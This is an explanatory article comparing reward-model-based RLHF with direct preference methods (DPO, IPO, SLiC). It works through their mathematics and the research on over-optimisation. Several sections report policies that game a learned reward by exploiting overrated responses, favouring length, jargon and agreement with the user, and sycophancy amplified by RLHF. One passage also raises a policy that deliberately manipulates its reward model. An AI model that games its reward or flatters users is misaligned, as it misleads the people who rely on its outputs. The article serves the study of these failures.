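# Learning a reward model or optimising preferences directly: over-optimisation and the gap between training loss and win rate

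## How do the two kinds of method learn from preferences?

A language model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers usually train it further on comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the language model learns to produce more of what they pick. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that comparisons are practical because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

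A reward-model-based method first fits a separate scoring model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A direct method adjusts the probabilities the language model assigns to the compared responses, without a separate scoring model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

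Both kinds of method can over-optimise, which means that past a certain point in training, the score or loss keeps improving while the responses stop getting better or get worse. A related problem is that the figures a developer watches during training can be a poor guide to how often people will prefer the finished model's responses. Explaining either problem requires knowing what each method computes, and the two have more mathematics in common than their training procedures suggest.

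### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Both kinds of method learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The second answer was preferred. The record shows which answer was preferred but doesn't include a grade for either.

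Getting from wins to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

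Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

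The model also assumes that preferences place all responses on a single scale, which is not always true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two common violations. People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and annotators disagree with one another in ways that a single reward function cannot express.

### Learning a reward model, then optimising against it

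A reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its training loss on a preference pair is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the observed choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's, and increases steadily in the opposite case.

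The second stage trains the language model, now called the policy and written π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E averages over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy itself. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which it imitated human-written answers. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point:

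KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))], again averaging over the policy's own responses.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It grows large when the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty, so each nat of divergence subtracts β units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a constraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

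Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the second stage cannot simply backpropagate the reward's gradient through the sampled response. Most RLHF work has instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts the drift penalty, β · log(π/π₀), from each score. A separate value model estimates how much reward to expect from a given point in the text. PPO makes a response's tokens more likely if the response did better than that estimate and less likely if it did worse. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to keep each update small, then samples again from the updated policy.

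The implementation in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats each response as an episode and each token as an action, starts the value model from the reward model's weights and keeps beta fixed. InstructGPT's training applies the penalty at every token, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out that this kind of training needs a lot of memory, because the reward and value networks may each be as large as the policy and are usually held in memory alongside it. They add that sampling in the training loop slows every step.

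### From the RLHF objective to DPO

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to avoid using a reward model, because a reliable one is hard to train and a bad one can do great damage to the policy. DPO starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The notation below omits the prompt x because the derivation applies to each prompt separately.

Take the objective and pull out a factor of −β. With a little rearranging it becomes

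−β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β log Z,

where π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the one best policy: the reference model, with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over beta, then rescaled.

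A small case makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. The weights are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.718 and 0.2 × 7.389, or 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to Z = 2.793. Dividing through gives the optimum:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability |
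|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 |

The policy does not always give the best response, C, because moving further from the reference model would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. Its average reward is 1.35, against 0.70 for the reference model, and its KL divergence is about 0.32 nats, so its objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, so its objective would be only 0.39, lower than the untrained reference model's 0.70.

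For a real language model nobody can compute Z, since it runs over every possible text. The way round this is to read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The unknown Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward. Subtract one response's reward from another's and β log Z cancels:

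P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π⋆(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π⋆(y₂)/π₀(y₂))).

This expresses the probability of a human choice with no reward model in it. The last step is to put the trainable policy π in the place of π⋆ and fit it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss on a preference pair is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))).

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if training has made it less likely. For the optimal policy in the example, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 shifted down by log Z = 1.03, so the gaps between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, exactly one choice of shift for each prompt turns it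 into an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

An update on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response y⁺ and lowers that of the rejected response y⁻. The update is scaled by a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. The weight is close to 1 when y⁻ has a much higher implicit reward than y⁺, 1/2 at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, and close to 0 when y⁺ has a much higher implicit reward than y⁻. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

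DPO needs only the fixed set of pairs and the probabilities that two models assign to the responses, so it trains without sampling new responses. Ideally, the compared responses come from the reference model. When a public dataset came from a different model that was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference to narrow the mismatch.

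### Other direct losses

DPO applies one convex penalty f(z) to z, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that other convex functions give other methods. They treat the problem as binary classification, where the aim is to get the sign of z right, and each f is a convex, sometimes smooth, substitute for counting errors.

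| Method | Loss f(z) | Once z passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | rises again |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | stays at zero |

The methods differ in the last column. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets. IPO's loss is lowest at a target margin and rises if the policy overshoots it. SLiC's hinge loss is flat beyond a set margin, so a pair that has reached it stops contributing to the gradient.

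The original versions of IPO and SLiC do not quite match the table. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* with a target of half a unit of implicit reward instead of one; doubling their coefficient turns one version into the other. SLiC differs more from its original. Zhao and colleagues applied the hinge to raw log-probabilities, without a reference model in the formula, and kept the policy near its starting point with a separate term that rewards it for reproducing chosen target texts. They also ran a version in which a ranking model, trained on the human preferences, labelled fresh samples from the starting model. Later comparisons that include "SLiC" usually use the form in the table.

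Beta appears in all of these losses, but it does not do quite the same job as in RLHF. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around the starting point, where z is zero. With ρ for the difference in log-ratios, so that z = βρ, the average loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) · β² · E[ρ²].

Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart. The last term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Relative to the push, this pull is half as strong for the logistic loss as for the squared loss, so a DPO run needs roughly twice the beta of an IPO run for the same restraint near the start. This difference matters less than what E averages over, which here is the pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form but averages over responses sampled from the current policy. The KL penalty therefore restrains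 the policy on the responses it currently tends to write, while a direct loss restrains it on responses collected beforehand.

### When the two routes lead to the same policy

In theory, the difference in data does not change the optimal policy. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising a direct loss is also optimal for the RLHF objective, provided the reward function minimises the same loss f. DPO and IPO use different losses, so they correspond to RLHF with different rewards and need not have the same optimal policy. DPO corresponds to an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, while the reward for IPO tracks how often a response beats a random draw from the data.

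The result holds under ideal conditions:

- Optimisation has to be perfect. The theorem compares global optima and has no bearing on the path there, or on a run that stops early.
- The comparisons have to cover every response a policy might produce. Suppose that in the example nobody had ever compared C with anything. The DPO loss would then fix only the ratio of A to B, at about 0.61, and a policy that never answers C would have the same loss as one that almost always does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a case of this kind for the IPO loss, with infinitely many solutions. RLHF would still have a single optimum, but for a score of C that no comparison had checked.
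- Preferences have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues weaken this condition: it is enough that some finite reward function fits the comparisons best. Even that fails when one response always wins, because the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of beta. With one or two labels per pair this is an everyday situation. A response that people prefer 80% of the time can easily win every comparison in a small sample.
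- The models have to be rich enough. The derivation lets the policy be any distribution and the reward any function, while a real network can represent only some of them and shares its parameters across all prompts.

No actual training run meets all four, and in practice the two routes do not arrive at the shared optimum.

### Win rate, and what over-optimisation means

Developers usually care less about the quantities described so far than about the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to that of a fixed opponent. The judge and opponent vary between studies. Zhao and colleagues counted how often a trained ranking model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses with human-written summaries in one task and with the test set's preferred responses in another. A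 win rate of 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the opponent. In theoretical work, the judge is the human population, and the win rate is the probability that a random person prefers a random response from one policy to a random response from the other.

The win rate can be calculated exactly for the three-response example. Against a random draw from the reference model, Bradley–Terry gives A a 35% chance of winning, B 57% and C 76%. The optimal policy produces them with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so its win rate over the reference model is about 63%. The policy that always answers C wins 76% of the time, although it scored worst of the three policies on the RLHF objective. Halving beta to 0.5 would raise the optimal policy's win rate to 71%, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the reference model.

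If the rewards are right, a lower beta only helps the win rate, but the rewards are learned and may be wrong. The usual terms for this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The proxy reward is the learned score that training optimises, and the gold reward is a better standard that represents true quality. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, so in their experiments a large, fixed reward model replaces the human judges. It labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and the experimenters can measure both scores at any point in training. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

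Over-optimisation is the stage at which the optimised quantity still improves while true quality stalls or falls. One wrong score is enough to produce it. Let the gold rewards in the example remain 0, 1 and 2, but let the reward model score B at 3 instead of 1. Lowering beta step by step, and computing the optimal policy each time, gives:

| Beta | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
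|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.14 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 2.63 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 2.91 | 1.08 |
| near 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy correctly ranks A as the worst response, so at first, taking probability away from A raises both the proxy and gold rewards. Once A has little probability left, further gains in proxy reward come from moving probability from C to B, which lowers the gold reward. The proxy column alone doesn't show when the gold reward starts to fall.

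A direct method has no separate proxy score to plot. It optimises its loss, and through the loss the margin in implicit reward on the training pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adapt the definition of over-optimisation by replacing the gold reward with the win rate as judged by GPT-4. Over-optimisation then means that the win rate falls as the policy moves further from the reference model, even if the loss is still falling.

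## How does a policy over-optimise a learned reward model?

In the three-response example, a single wrong score made the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rose. A real reward model scores an unlimited range of texts, and some of its scores are bound to be too high. Training a policy to raise its score is in effect a search for high-scoring responses, and a wide enough search finds the overrated ones.

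Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. They drew samples from a language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With 10 samples, they kept "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, they kept a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, the gold score was back up at 0.55, for an answer about potholes. Gold scores for a single question are erratic, but their average over many prompts follows a simple curve.

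### Where the wrong scores come from

One source of error is that the policy, as it changes, produces kinds of text that no annotator compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This mismatch can exist even before policy training starts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the responses in open preference datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models.

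The other source, present even on familiar text, is that reward models pick up spurious features, which go along with human approval in the training data without being the reason for it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible. The reward models' choices differed from the majority vote of three people on 39.4% of pairs. More of a feature made a response more likely to win with a strong reward model (an average correlation of +0.36) and slightly less likely to win with people (−0.12). The models could have learned this from modest imbalances in the training data. When only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%.

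*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew towards long answers in the preference data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related errors in all five reward models they tested, but the direction varied. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter that bias, gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. All five scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged ones.

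The reward model's error on some features depends on the prompt. For each of many prompts, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares 64 responses that agree with the user with 64 that correct the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on some prompts but not others. The share of such prompts varied by subject and was slightly higher when the prompt put more pressure on the model.

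The two sources need not have the same effect on the gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy reward c, the average gold reward is

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real, so the proxy overstates the improvement but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues expect many spurious features to act the same way. If long answers tend to be better only because informative answers are long, selecting for length wastes effort but does no harm. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to distance from the training data, as when longer answers were always better in the comparisons but stop being better beyond some length. The features that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured make this distinction less clear. They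 correlate negatively with human preferences, so a policy that added more of them would produce responses that people judge somewhat worse.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, as their gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

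They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the distribution of returned responses and the starting model's is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

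Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure gold reward relative to the starting model. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two formulas. In both, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

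Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b·d.

This illustration uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n, and a = 0.4 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning. These values are made up, chosen to give the curves a realistic shape.

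| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | **0.75** | 0.66 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 5.3 | – | **0.79** |
| 64 | 8 | – | 0.70 |

With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Reaching 16 nats would take 24 million, so in practice few people would over-optimise this far by sampling. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 28 nats and then falls slowly. It would return to its starting level only at about 207 nats.

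The table reproduces two of the experimental findings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, and its gold reward peaked somewhat higher. The same number of nats therefore has a different effect on the gold reward under each method. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

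Larger proxies were more robust. In the reinforcement-learning runs, every proxy size could be fitted with the same value of a, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have large effects because it appears in an exponent. Lowering b from 0.15 to 0.12 in the illustration would move the peak from 28 to 106 nats and raise the gold reward there from 0.79 to 1.24.

A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow the curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve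 to results from direct methods.

### Why a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main runs, then repeated the training with penalties of several strengths. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much like stopping training early.

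The proxy reward is higher because the exact solution of the RLHF objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. But the KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is the same whether the policy moves towards an overrated response or an equally likely good one.

This result comes from one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Even in the runs without a penalty, PPO limited how far the policy moved in each update. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A penalty can still be a convenient way to choose a stopping point, but the developer needs another measurement to know where the gold reward peaks.

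### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping a policy very close to the reference model does not guarantee any real improvement when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. Extreme values are then still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

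The proof builds a policy that chases rare, extreme scores:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the probability of responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged.
2. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t multiplies rewards of t or more.
3. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t) / P), where P is the probability that the reference model exceeds t.
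4. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t. So as t increases, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain in proxy reward stays at c or more.

Suppose the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ and c is 1. The change takes about 0.08 nats at t = 100 and 0.002 nats at t = 10,000. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the change would take 0.94 nats at t = 100 and about 1 nat at t = 10,000, so a higher threshold would not reduce the nats needed.

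Since c can be any number, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. These policies nearly always respond as the reference model does, so if the gold reward has no heavy tail, their gold reward is about the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. By contrast, they prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the gold reward grow without limit.

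The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Existing reward models also don't seem to have the heavy tails it requires. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every sequence, so heavier tails remain possible.

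Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors in that study were not independent of quality, and they give an example in which the gold reward declines even though the errors have light tails. In the example, the gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy has no error on responses with a gold reward outside the range −1 to 1, and a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 on those inside it, so it is right on average at every level of quality. A response with a proxy reward above 6 is about a million times more likely to have a gold reward inside that range and a large positive error than to have a gold reward above 6. As selection gets stricter, the average gold reward goes back to zero.

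Other theoretical work supports the point that both the tails and the relation between error and goal matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors whose tail follows a power law and is heavier than the goal's, and finds that among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the goal keeps rising under optimisation, whatever their correlation. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to fall on options of low value, the goal drops to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes it drop faster.

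Experimenters can also create heavy tails on purpose. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the magnitude of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The transformation preserves the order of any two scores, so accuracy on preference pairs could not have distinguished the altered proxy from the original.

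### How much improvement the preference data can support

Collecting more comparisons can reduce errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. The researchers found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

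Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows. The best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(K, log M)).

With a small budget, the policy cannot move far enough to use all the information in the data. A larger budget helps only until the policy has used that information, after which moving further brings no more real improvement.

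Their theoretical model treats post-training as using noisy information to pick the best of many options. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For a given prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way. The upper bound on how far its average reward can exceed μ has two parts.

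**The KL budget.** For any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the log of the average of exp(f) under that second one. Take f to be λ times the chosen response's reward above μ, for a positive number λ. Under the reference policy this reward is normal, so the log term is at most λ²s²/2. Dividing by λ gives

gain ≤ K/λ + λs²/2.

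The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data carry no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the comparisons gives μ on average. Any gain must come from responses that appear in the comparisons and suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a policy that always chose the best of them could gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

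Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when the budget and the data are large. In this construction, they compare every pair within a small set of responses.

The first limit is a straight line in d, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. But the theory gives an upper bound and does not by itself predict a decline in gold reward. If the proxy score were each response's true expected reward given the data, the gold reward would on average equal the proxy reward, and more optimisation would never hurt. The gold reward can decline only if the proxy gets those expectations wrong, as trained reward models do.

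For the experiment, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 comparisons upwards. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, four formulas fitted these peaks as follows:

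| Peak gold reward as a linear function of | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, the R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over this range, so the two formulas fit almost equally well. The log M formula fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

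The budget K should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some improvement, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing K by only about 0.7 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40% if p is close to 1.

The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one, because a developer can't directly observe p, which measures how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The experiment tested how the peak grows with the data, but not whether it occurs at the predicted budget. Its largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, which is below log M for the largest datasets. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy; they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the RLHF optimum. In Gao and colleagues' runs,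 reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget that suits sampling could stop a PPO run well before its peak.

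## How can over-optimisation happen without a reward model?

In RLHF, a policy over-optimises when it learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Direct methods also over-optimise, even though they have no reward model to exploit and usually train on a fixed set of pairs. This often happens before the policy has seen every pair once, so it can't be explained only by going over the same examples too many times, which is the main danger in ordinary supervised learning.

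### Win rates under DPO, IPO and SLiC

In a 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the TL;DR dataset, which has about 92,000 pairs of summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model on the pairs for one epoch (a single pass) with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at one of seven values of beta. They tested each model at four points during the epoch and again at the end. In each test, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 chose between its summaries and the human-written ones in the dataset.

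With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a low beta, which moved furthest from the reference model, mostly had their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch. The KL divergence then kept rising while the win rate fell, and the training loss showed little sign of the decline.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats DPO's problem as overfitting to the training pairs rather than reward over-optimisation, because DPO never uses a reward model to score newly generated responses. The causes may well differ, but repetition cannot explain the fall in win rate in these runs, which began before the policy had seen any pair twice.

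IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and ended with a lower KL divergence at the same beta. Part of the difference in KL divergence comes from scale, since the same beta constrains DPO less. The shape of the loss probably matters too, because only IPO penalises margins that overshoot the target. SLiC just stops rewarding wider margins, and it did no better than DPO.

The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. It moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did and had lower win rates. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it hardly over-optimised. In Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiments, the size of the policy made little difference, but larger proxy reward models were more robust. In a direct method, one network supplies both the policy and the implicit reward, which may be why its size matters.

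Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted the win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

The pattern extends beyond Pythia and summaries. Rafailov and colleagues found it with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B, trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses. The models' win rates against their starting versions rose for the first few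 epochs and then dropped sharply. The decline came later than with Pythia, perhaps because the researchers trained only small added matrices, roughly 1% of the parameters.

*Olmo 3* (2025) provides less direct evidence from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for response length, from 69.1% to 78.6%. But its scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell, from 83.9 to 80.6 and from 37.0 to 34.4. These results show that a higher win rate can come with worse performance on other tasks, though one DPO checkpoint is not enough to tell whether the win rate had peaked.

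### Length is only part of the explanation

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer responses as training goes on, even after the win rate has stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO objective and retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It still over-optimised, possibly more than the uncorrected version, and performed worse than that version at low KL divergence.

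Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well response length predicted implicit reward, using each model's responses to held-out prompts. Length predicted implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. At every size, it was a better predictor when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features.

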